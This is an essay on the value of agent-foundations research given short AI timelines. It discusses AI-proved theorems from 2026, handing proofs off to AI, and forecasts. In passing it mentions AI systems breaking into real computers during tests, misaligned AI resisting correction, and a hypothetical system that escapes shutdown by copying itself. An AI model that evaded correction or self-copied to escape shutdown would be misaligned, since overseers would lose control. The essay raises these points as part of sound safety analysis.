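The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is close to what Nesov had in mind. Quantum computers can factor large numbers far faster than any known method for ordinary computers, because factoring has a hidden pattern. Nobody knew whether quantum computers could also be exponentially faster at yes-or-no questions about random data, which almost never has a pattern. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis replaced this question with one about polynomials, as Aaronson recounts in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture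 proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

Earlier researchers had shown that if a quantum computer reads its input T times, the chance that it answers yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that whenever such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a large influence on it. The guaranteed size of that influence may depend on the degree, but not on the number of bits. They proved that if the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer could imitate the quantum one on most inputs without many more readings. It would read the most influential bit, then the most influential of the remaining bits, and so on until the rest hardly mattered.

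PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates influence with the polynomial 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, where each x is 0 or 1. The fourth bit accounts for about 86% of the variance. A computer that reads only this bit can predict the polynomial's value to within 0.15.

So people had already proved everything except one exact statement about polynomials. Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran a research system on an unreleased Anthropic model, and the system had a complete proof during the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The proof builds on earlier ideas by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. People had also proved special cases, and a 2019 attempt at the whole conjecture was wrong. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years.

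For matrix multiplication, people posed an exact question, but many researchers expected the wrong answer. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many expected it to be exactly 2. OpenAI's models proved that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

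OpenAI published a method that achieves 9/4 in early October and a proof that no method can do better in late November. Several people soon found their own proofs of the October result, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it for specialists. The November proof surprised even people who had doubted that the answer was 2. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

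Axiom Math, another startup, gave its AI agents far more to start with. Their task was to rewrite in Lean the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. The agents received a plan that drew on 139 papers and books and divided the work into 108 milestones, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the result was about 43.1 million lines of code, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

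The work also exposed mistakes. Axiom had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published proof, and the most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) notes that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. According to the Chinese news report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (Huxiu, 2026), one step of the 1986 proof fails for a particular group. Ronald Solomon and another expert, Richard Lyons, helped with the repair, which used a new theorem and a theory Solomon had developed in 1976.

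These cases support Nesov's claim that AI can continue human work. An OpenAI proof continues the work of the mathematician Henry Yuen, who studied how quickly the chance of winning shrinks when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once. The proof "starts from where my paper left off", Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, and gets past the limits of his method with techniques that he thinks specialists in other fields collectively knew.

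But the cases differ greatly in how much of the proof people had already found. They had nearly all of it for the classification, but almost none for the lower bound on matrix multiplication, where earlier bounds left the exponent at 2. The problems shared an exact criterion for success. This suggests that a half-finished proof may be less useful to future AI systems than a well-chosen question that is precise enough for its answer to be checked.

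### Tiling and the meaning of "agent"

Parts of agent foundations already resemble these problems. A theorist could write Demski and colleagues' definition of trust between moments in Lean and add one of the weaker assumptions they are trying for their more realistic agent. The theorist could then ask an AI to find a proof or a counterexample, either of which would be useful.

Asking the AI to choose the assumption is riskier. Lean would accept a theorem that assumed its own conclusion, because the theorem would be true. The theorist therefore needs to decide in advance what makes an answer good. For example, they could require that the assumption not involve self-modification and that at least one agent with limited computing power satisfy it. They could also test the definitions on Newcomb's problem, where causal decision theory should fail to tile. A person could apply these tests without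 following a long proof.

Nobody can delegate the question of what counts as an agent to an AI in the same way. Defining an agent as anything that acts as if it were maximising some measure of value would include everything, even a rock, which acts as if it were maximising the time it spends lying on the ground. An AI could prove many theorems from this definition, and Lean would accept them all, but they would not help anyone tell an agent from a rock.

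A vague question can become precise, however. In 1948, Claude Shannon wanted a measure of uncertainty. He listed a few properties it should have, such as being larger when there are more equally likely outcomes, and proved that only one formula has them all, apart from the choice of unit. Theorists could try something similar for agency by listing things a definition must include, such as a cat, things it must exclude, such as a rock, and general properties it should have. An AI might then find a definition that passes every test but is still wrong about a company or a language model, which would help the theorists see what to add to the list.

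AI systems can come up with new concepts as well as apply existing ones. In the matrix proof, OpenAI's model assigned a "price" to each object and treated it like a distance, which turned the problem into one about triangles. This idea was useful because it led to a proof of an exact statement. The search for a definition of "agent" has no such statement to prove yet, so it is harder to tell a useful new idea from an impressive but useless one.

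Reports from agent-foundations researchers fit this pattern. In March 2026, someone asked in the online discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* whether anyone was trying this. A colleague of David Lorell, evidently Wentworth, replied that Lorell tried to pass work to language models at least once a day on average. According to the reply, the models were most useful for finding facts that were already known, and occasionally they completed a conceptually simple but technically dense proof. On anything novel they were almost always useless, because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

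Asked later about two newer models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, Lorell's side replied that they were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that it was still unclear how well they could develop novel theory. Both models had been released, unlike the ones behind the autumn's proofs. It would be unwise to assume that AI's weakness in novel theory will last.

AI has also helped with the mathematics after a person had chosen what to study. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) treats a person at different times as different players in a game, who can end up with a result that is bad for all of them, a problem close to tiling. The author had already built a simple model of self-sabotage, and developed the new mathematics with substantial help from AI.

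### Who would set the AI to work

Even if an AI system could finish the theory, someone would have to ask it to. In the discussion of Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic argued that this decision would probably lie with the leaders of AI companies, or with AI systems to which they had delegated it. If those leaders do not respect a line of research, their AI workforce will probably not pursue it, and the earlier human work will have been wasted. Jurkovic concluded that theorists should build their credibility, develop a widely accepted explanation of how their research would help, and build good relations with the companies, which might want human experts to supervise large numbers of AI researchers for a while.

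Wentworth thought this gave company leaders too much importance. He argued that no company had a lasting lead, and that as long as one of them kept selling access to a model close to the best, outsiders could do whatever research they liked with it. He thought the important thing was for theorists to learn to use AI researchers well themselves.

Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies would still have far more computing power. He argued that once AI could automate research, they would use more of that computing power on their own projects and sell less of it, and outsiders could not keep up. Wentworth doubted that alignment research would need so much computing power. He also thought it would remain good business for some companies to build models and others to use them.

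The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Wentworth on cost. In August OpenAI solved ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000, but he notes that it had not said how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

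The cost can be much higher for a very hard problem. Slashdot quotes a report that OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing power. A theorist living on small grants might be able to raise $2,000 for a tiling theorem, but not millions. Nobody yet knows how expensive the important questions in agent foundations will be to solve.

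Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, was closer to the truth about access than Wentworth. Ruthenis expected companies to stop selling their best models once these became too useful for cyberattacks or for starting businesses, or to sell them only to large, approved customers. He added that a 90-day delay would matter much more if AI were improving very quickly, since the gap in ability could be as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He hoped some friendly organisation would get early access and share it with alignment researchers.

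OpenAI's August and October results both came from models it had not released. PSI's proof did too, but PSI was an outsider that had obtained special access, much as Ruthenis had suggested. OpenAI has since released Astra, the model behind the August results, so outsiders may have to wait only months for such models. This delay hardly matters if timelines are longer than a few years, but if they are very short, it could take up most of the time in which a hand-off would be useful.

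Jurkovic's advice about credibility also looks sensible. According to Aaronson, everyone in PSI's field seemed to agree that the problem it chose was centrally important. People inside and outside the companies are more likely to work on such a problem than on one whose importance a few theorists have yet to explain.

### Whether the AI has to be trustworthy

A commenter called Kajus agreed that people could in principle hand theory over to AI, but thought everything depended on whether they could trust that AI. Another, Haiku, said they could not trust it, because it would be misaligned and AI was becoming more resistant to correction as it became more powerful. Kumar worried that the argument assumed powerful AI would have little agency. A fourth commenter replied that current systems did have little, which was a fair answer in April 2025 but is a poor one now that AI systems work on research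 for days and some have broken into real computers during tests.

For proofs, the objection has a good answer. Lean checks a proof the same way whether or not the AI that wrote it is honest, so a person who understands the theorem does not need to trust whoever proved it. The check matters even when nobody is dishonest. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three papers that nobody had formalized in Lean, after someone found a sign error.

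But people still have to read the statement carefully. The Lean file that states the matrix theorem is short and clear, but it leaves out programs that use division, which the paper's main theorem covers. This matters little here, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent for most number systems of interest. A similar omission could be serious in safety research. Suppose an AI proposes a definition under which a system accepts correction if it never interferes with its off switch. Even if every theorem about this definition were correct, a system could meet it and still escape by copying itself to another computer before being switched off.

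People therefore need to trust the AI most where a question is still vague. One commenter in the thread wrote that people should probably assume less good faith from AI researchers than from human ones, which makes it harder to hand over questions whose answers are difficult to explain or judge. This is also the best reason to think that human theorists can contribute something an AI could not easily replace. Even if the AI is better at finding definitions, people have their own reasons to examine them, and doing more of that work before AI researchers arrive would leave less to take on trust.

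If an AI can be trusted to choose the definitions, ordinary training has probably worked fairly well, and the theory is less likely to be what prevents disaster. If training has not worked, the theory matters more, but handing the work to an AI is more dangerous. Computer-checkable proofs help in both cases, but only with questions that people have already made precise.

Haiku and Teixeira also pointed out that AI would speed up the development of more powerful AI as well as safety research. Suppose a theory needs another thirty years of work and there are ten years left. If AI makes everything ten times as fast, the theory needs three years and there is one year left, which is still too late. The hand-off helps with timing only if theory speeds up more than AI development does. That is plausible, since building a new model requires large training runs, which proving a theorem does not. A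 pause could also help if it stopped companies from building more capable systems but let people keep using existing ones for mathematics.

### How much the hand-off adds

A commenter called Charbel-Raphaël accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory was probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still made such research about ten times less useful. Charbel-Raphaël's main reason was that people could test current systems or work on policy instead of deep theory. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected that researchers who had invested in theory might find the argument convincing because it justified what they were already doing.

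The worked example shows how a tenfold reduction compares with no hand-off at all. In the short scenario, r, the amount by which the programme raises the chance of having a theory in time, was only 0.01. Suppose the prospect of a hand-off raises it to 0.10 and changes nothing else:

| Timeline | Contribution without hand-off | Share | Contribution with hand-off | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.00036 | 3% | 0.00360 | 23% |
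| Medium | 0.00300 | 24% | 0.00300 | 19% |
| Long | 0.00900 | 73% | 0.00900 | 58% |
| Total | 0.01236 | 100% | 0.01560 | 100% |

The total rises by 26%, but most of the value still comes from the long scenario. On these numbers, the hand-off adds to the bet on long timelines but does not replace it. The short scenario would contribute as much as the long one only if r reached 0.25.

Leverage in the short scenario is now 0.006. That is a tenth of the leverage in the long scenario, up from a hundredth before. Charbel-Raphaël's guess therefore fits the hand-off argument quite well. Contrary to Nesov's title, short timelines still reduce the research's value, but by much less than if people had to finish the theory alone. The objection about other uses of the time still stands. Someone certain of a short timeline could expect the programme to lower the chance of disaster by 0.6 percentage points,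 but should do something else if the same people could achieve more that way.

The table may also overstate the programme's value, because r measures only what the programme adds. In the long scenario, AI systems would have years to develop a theory of agents even if people had never started one. If that halved r in that scenario, from 0.50 to 0.25, the total would be 0.0111, 10% lower than without any hand-off. Someone who expects AI to handle everything, including the definitions, should therefore value human theory less than before. The argument is strongest if AI becomes very good at proving things but remains worse at deciding what to prove, or harder to trust with that decision.

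Charbel-Raphaël also worried that a mistaken theory could do harm, because future AI systems might build on it and entrench its mistakes. The 2026 results are reassuring about some kinds of mistake. An AI proved that the matrix exponent is not 2, although many experts expected it to be. Axiom's agents worked from a published proof that contained a serious error, and the error was found. But a computer can find a false step in a proof far more easily than a person can notice that a definition has left something out. If theorists hand over a bad definition of trust, AI systems could prove many impressive theorems that are correct for that definition but don't describe trust.

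### Definitions before long proofs

If a hand-off is likely, theorists should change the order in which they tackle problems. Suppose a tiling proof would take a theorist two years, but a year from now an AI will be able to find it in a week. A theorist who starts today will finish almost a year after the AI does. Jurkovic made a similar point about projects that need a lot of engineering. He thought people should put them off until AI greatly reduces the work involved, but he noted that a finished piece of engineering might impress the people whose support the research needs.

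Writing definitions, problem statements and tests of a good answer is a better use of the same two years. One commenter on Nesov's post concluded that the most important things to have ready were a way to verify an approach and some evidence about whether it could work. For tiling, that would mean writing down exactly what trust between moments requires, which agents should pass and which should fail, and which assumptions would make a theorem worthless. Records of failed attempts would also help an AI avoid repeating them and help a person judge its proposals.

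Theorists would still have reason to attempt proofs, because trying to prove something is one of the best ways to discover that a definition is wrong. A few weeks on a proof may be enough to find the problem. It makes less sense to spend years on the technical details of a theorem whose statement is already clear.

The same reasoning changes which problems deserve attention. When Demski's questions are already clear, people could leave much of the proving to AI. Clarifying the question would help most in the case of an AI that describes the world in different terms from people, where his ideas are still murky. Work on that case is slower and less certain, and it may not produce a precise question.

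People will also need time to understand whatever the AI systems produce. Aaronson expects it might take years to understand the recent proofs, though he accepts that they are correct. Mathematicians can often wait, because a theorem stays true whether or not anyone understands why. But someone deciding whether to rely on a theory of trust before switching on a powerful system has less time, and needs people who already know the subject well enough to judge whether the theorem applies to that system.

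## How much time the theory needs, and how much is left

Leaving the long proofs to AI would shorten the work, but people would still have to clarify the questions before companies build superhuman AI. Nobody knows exactly how long clarifying the questions or building superhuman AI will take, though there is some evidence about both.

### A record of about forty researcher-years

Scott Garrabrant estimated that MIRI had about four agent-foundations researchers over the decade to 2021, counting only those whose work was public enough for outsiders to judge. That is about 40 researcher-years, which a university department of forty researchers matches in one year, so Garrabrant thought MIRI's slow progress was weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

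Even 40 may overstate the effort behind today's theory. Garrabrant divides MIRI's research into three periods, beginning in 2001, 2014 and 2017, and says almost all the people changed from one to the next. He thinks they were all pursuing the same subject, but each new group had to learn it before adding to it.

The dates of the main results give a rough idea of the pace. Logical induction appeared in 2016, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism in 2020, and Garrabrant's finite factored sets, a way to infer the order of events from statistics, in 2021. The tiling theorems of Demski and colleagues and Wyeth and Hutter's proofs about embedded agents came in 2025. That is six results in nine years, or one every 18 months, though someone else might choose a slightly different list. At that pace, the theory could be ready in 2031 if it needs three more results of that size, or in about 2041 if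 it needs ten. Turning the theory into a tool would take more time, and Wentworth once allowed five years for that.

More people could speed this up if they can divide the work. Four people would need ten years to do another 40 researcher-years of work, while thirteen would need about three. In 2021 Garrabrant thought it plausible that abstraction, Wentworth's topic, would get much more attention over the next decade than over the last. That may turn out to be right, since Lorell and Duleba have joined Wentworth. Tiling has received less attention, and by 2024 Demski was almost the only person working on it.

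One sceptic argues that extra people would not help much, because new sciences need calendar time. A field's first framing of its problems rarely answers the questions that later seem fundamental, so the field has to go through several. On this view, each change takes decades at best and centuries at worst. Carnot's 1824 theory of heat engines, for example, treated heat as a fluid that an engine does not use up. Rudolf Clausius corrected this in 1850, after James Joule's experiments had shown that work turns into heat. A hundred more theorists in 1825 might not have helped without Joule's measurements.

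Some theories developed faster, but they usually have a long history too. Shannon's theory of information appeared almost complete in 1948, more than twenty years after Harry Nyquist began to analyse how fast a telegraph line can carry messages.

Garrabrant says that the focus of agent foundations moved from agents that reason about themselves, in 2014, to embedded agency and then to abstraction. Two changes in about seven years could mean that the field moves faster than older sciences did, or that it has not yet found a framing good enough to keep. Either way, at its present size the field probably needs at least ten more years and may well need several decades.

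### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. For much of 2026, AI progress seemed to be behind this schedule. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this estimate to about 75%.

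The group's forecasts moved gradually at first. One milestone it forecasts is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly since then.

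In November the forecasts moved sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give dates for two kinds of AI:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. All the authors think this will probably happen in 2027. Until then even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.
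- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is very close to what "timeline" refers to in this debate. The authors give it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR. It put Anthropic's progress at about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

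| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that each gain in AI ability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

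The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use the same estimate of the same company, and others depend on staff reports that may be too optimistic. The full model gives a later date when its runs must also match the much smaller speed-up of May 2026. But some of the simpler methods ignore the further acceleration that automated research would bring, and this omission would make their dates too late.

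Other forecasters are only slightly more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who made the early case for prosaic alignment, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz adds that many people are sceptical, and that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift the dates a lot.

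The important deadline for a theory of agents is when a company hands its research to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which comes before the arrival of AI that can do everything. That system will then design its successors, so people would want any theory of trust between an AI and its successor before the handover. If the handover happens at the end of 2027, agent foundations has about a year left. At its past pace, the field would produce at most one more main result in that time.

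### The case for longer timelines

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 discussion with Abram Demski, former MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that nobody had good grounds for confident forecasts that AGI would arrive soon. He thinks general intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms that computers do not contain by default, and he saw no strong evidence that AI companies had found most of them. He argued that someone who does not know how many ideas are missing should spread their probability for AGI's arrival over a long period. He put the chance that the companies' current line of work would lead to AGI by 2030 at less than 4%.

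Demski compared the long rise in what language models could do to water building up behind a dam. Benson-Tilsen answered that the water came from a second dam upstream, which was already fully open. He meant that the models had improved by absorbing what people had written, and that this source would run out. He also thought people had learned from chatbots that the models are surprisingly capable, but had missed that holding a fluent conversation takes less general intelligence than they had assumed.

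Demski replied that companies had already changed their methods twice to get past such limits. A model that only imitates text is limited by what people can write. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it further, to what a computer can check. He also argued that AI might not need to be creative to speed up AI research. If AI can build a professor's idea in a few weeks, instead of the thirty years it takes generations of students, people can try out all the ideas they already have.

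Demski started with a 50 to 60% chance of superintelligence by about 2030 and ended with about 30%. He admitted that his estimates depended heavily on whom he had last spoken to. His median was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo. That is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any one person's forecast, including the ones from November.

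Both agreed in 2025 that AI did poorly on new problems. Demski found that a model could explain category theory, a branch of mathematics, like a good textbook but made basic mistakes as soon as he asked about something slightly new. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, the model usually assumed what it was supposed to prove. The proofs of long-open conjectures in 2026 have made these observations out of date. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt has conceded a bet he made in 2025 that AI would not write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

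Benson-Tilsen had also listed three things that language models probably would not do in the next few years. One was to come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians. This prediction is now largely out of date. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers that OpenAI released in October, and has no doubt that mathematicians who understood them could use them to do new things. It is still uncertain how many of these ideas will become standard concepts, since few people have had time to study them.

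His second prediction was that models would not do insightful science on their own. This is harder to judge because it depends heavily on what "on their own" means. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. But someone who responds to each new result by asking for a little more independence will never have to change their mind. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson complains about people who do this, and Demski raised the same worry in the dialogue.

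The third prediction was that no model trained on 300 times less data would match the models of the time. It is about data efficiency, and the new proofs are not evidence for or against it. Demski mentioned a research competition in which small models, trained on about as much language as a person encounters, had matched GPT-2, a 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 was far weaker than the models they were discussing.

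One reader of the dialogue thought language models lacked the ability to pursue goals in the world, because they could not run a vending-machine business or finish a children's video game without special help. The reader said that reliable success at realistic programming tasks of 8 to 16 hours would be a reason to reconsider. AI systems now work on research problems for days.

Benson-Tilsen could still argue that the companies are going faster in the wrong direction. He accepted that AI might speed up their existing work but denied that this work would supply the missing ideas, and he may be right. But much of his evidence that ideas were missing was AI's poor performance on new problems, and without that evidence, a chance below 4% is very hard to defend.

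### What the shorter forecasts do to the bet

The worked example gave the short scenario a probability of 60%. Someone persuaded by the November forecasts might raise this to 80%, and lower the medium and long scenarios to 15% and 5%. If everything else stays the same, the example becomes:

| Timeline | Old P | New P | Leverage | New contribution | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.0006 | 0.00048 | 9% |
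| Medium | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.012 | 0.00180 | 34% |
| Long | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00300 | 57% |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.00528 | 100% |

The total value falls by 57%, from 0.01236 to 0.00528. The long scenario still accounts for 57% of what remains, although its probability is now only 5%. Shorter forecasts therefore make the research much less valuable, but it is still mainly a bet on long timelines.

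The result depends heavily on how the remaining 20% is divided. Demski argued in 2025 that the yearly chance of superintelligence would drop sharply after 2030, because companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on computing. Failure by then would also be evidence that deep learning is not enough. Someone who agrees might swap the last two probabilities, giving 5% to the medium scenario and 15% to the long one. The total would then be 0.01008, only 18% lower than in the original example. Two people who both put the chance of a short timeline at 80% can therefore disagree by a factor of almost two about the value of this research.

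If someone were nearly certain of the short scenario and put 95% on it, 4% on the medium and 1% on the long, the total value would fall by 87%.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued earlier in 2026 that people should not be nearly certain and should instead have "broad timelines", a probability distribution that covers everything from a few years to many decades, because well-informed experts have disagreed for so long. He points out that even Kokotajlo had a broad distribution. At the time, Kokotajlo gave AI at the level of top experts only a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned was 2038, and his 80% range ran from three years to a hundred.

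Ord's forecast roughly corresponds to a 10% chance of the short scenario, 30% of the medium and 60% of the long. With those figures, the research is worth about 0.040, or seven and a half times as much as with the shorter forecast above. So people who agree about everything except timelines can reach different conclusions about whether the research is worth funding.

Ord also showed how to discount a slow project. He was considering writing another book, which he thought would take about five years to have an effect. He gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving before then, so the book kept 80% of its value. His median for the arrival of such AI was twelve years away, so by the same calculation a theory that took twenty years would keep less than half its value. For someone who sees an 80% chance of transformative AI within three years, even the book would keep less than 20%.

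Ord wrote before METR's report and might give different figures now. His argument from disagreement has become somewhat weaker, because several of the best-known forecasters have revised their estimates in the same direction. But they did so largely in response to that report, and they could reverse those revisions if later measurements of AI's effect on research turn out lower.

### Which timelines deserve the effort

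People who agree on how likely each timeline is can still disagree about which one to prepare for. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover probably has the most leverage if full automation comes in two to ten years.

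The earlier formula left out how much the future would be worth, assuming it was the same in every scenario. Forethought estimates that, if people avoid a takeover, the future would be worth 30 to 50% more with a medium timeline than with a short one. A short timeline makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power. Forethought also estimates that the future would be worth 55 to 90% more with a medium timeline than with a long one, mainly because a long timeline would give authoritarian governments more influence.

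Suppose someone can lower the risk by one percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035. On these estimates, preparing for automation in 2027 has more leverage only if it would lower the risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well achieve this, but donors usually can't, because new projects need time before they can spend money well.

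Agent-foundations researchers are experienced and could start at once, but the advice to focus on short timelines does not suit their present work. In the worked example, their leverage is twenty times as high in the medium scenario as in the short one, so a difference of 30 to 50% hardly matters. To help in the short scenario, they would need to do different work. Forethought's estimates matter more in the choice between medium and long. With the midpoint of each range and the new probabilities, the medium scenario accounts for 46% of the programme's value and the long one for 45%. On these figures, theorists should put more weight on results that could be ready in about ten years.

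A reader of Ord's argument gave four reasons for thinking that short timelines have more leverage:

- Fewer people have worked on the problem so far.
- The world will have changed less, so plans are easier to make.
- The danger is greater.
- People think more practically about events that are close.

The reader gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance that it would be within five. The reader also said that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI arrives sooner.

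A serious difficulty for agent foundations is that a theory finished in 2038 can't help before then, while a better way to monitor today's models would help in 2028 and might still help in 2038. Monitoring's advantage shrinks if companies change the way they build AI, because the method might stop working.

The danger may also be lower if timelines are long. Forethought expects a slower takeoff in that case, meaning that AI would take longer to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. This would give people more warning and more time to use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. In an online discussion about funding safety research, one commenter argued that companies will rely on such methods even if good theory exists, because they are many times easier. The commenter expected these methods to succeed if takeoff is slow and to fail if it is fast.

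In that case, theory would be finished mainly in futures where it is less needed. The worked example instead assumed that a finished, fitting theory has the same 20% chance of making the difference in every scenario. If that chance is 10% in the long scenario, the total with the new probabilities falls from 0.00528 to 0.00378, and the medium scenario becomes the largest contributor, at 48%.

A long timeline could also make theory matter more, despite a slower takeoff, if it led to AI that is harder to align. Forethought's main reason to doubt that longer timelines are safer is that today's AI might be unusually easy to align, because it learns so much about human values from human text. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games, for example, would not have that advantage.

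### Whether theorists should wait for more time

In the same discussion, a funder described two futures in which agent foundations would be most useful. In one, progress in AI stalls for years. In the other, developers build an AI that is safe enough to do alignment research, governments or companies halt work on anything stronger, and people use existing theory to check the AI's results. The commenter found checking an AI's work the best argument for agent foundations. But if a halt would suddenly provide more time than anyone expected, the commenter argued, researchers should put off slow work until they know they have that time, and work on things that help soon in the meantime.

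This would be good advice if people could start slow work at full speed. Forethought warns that not all work for long timelines can be "costlessly deferred", and agent foundations is a clear example, because it needs people with unusual training. Suppose a newcomer takes four years to become a productive researcher, which is about the length of a fast doctorate. The table shows how many years of research one person could do during a pause:

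| Length of pause | Already trained when it begins | Training starts when it begins | Research lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | None | 100% |
| 5 years | 5 years | 1 year | 80% |
| 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 40% |
| 30 years | 30 years | 26 years | 13% |

The field loses little by waiting only if the pause is as long as the one MIRI's leaders want. A field that had waited would gain little or nothing from a shorter pause. A stall in AI progress would be even worse for this strategy, because nobody would announce how long it would last, and people might not realise they had ten years until most of that time had passed.

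Training people in advance also takes four years that they could have spent on other safety work. If a five-year pause has a 10% chance of happening, training someone now adds an expected 0.4 years of research during the pause and gives up four years of other work. That is a good exchange only if a year of theory during a pause is worth at least ten times as much as a year of other work today. If a pause had a 50% chance, it would need to be worth only twice as much. The research that people do while they learn would lower both multiples somewhat.

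So the commenter is probably right that the field should not train hundreds of theorists in the hope of a pause that may never come. The argument is weaker for people who already know the subject. They could do other work now and return later, but many would not return. If ten experienced researchers stayed and each taught three students, the field would have forty people four years into a pause. With no experienced researchers left, the first students would have to learn from the old papers.

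## Whether the theory fits systems made by deep learning

More time helps agent foundations only if the finished theory applies to the AI systems that people build. In the worked example, the chance that it applies (f) rose from 0.3 with a short timeline to 0.6 with a long one, on the assumption that a successor to deep learning would suit the theory better. If f stayed at 0.3 in every scenario, the research would lose 42% of its value.

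The theory might also fit deep learning well enough to be useful even if nothing replaces deep learning. So whether the systems that matter will come from deep learning is a separate question from whether a theory of agents would help us understand them if they do.

### The case for a successor

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expects another kind of AI to overtake today's language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes cites the human brain as proof that a much better learning method exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The algorithm can't be very complicated, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit into a rather small genome. Yet with this one design people invented farming, science and rockets, which had little to do with life on the African savannah.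 Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has discovered yet and which language models lack.

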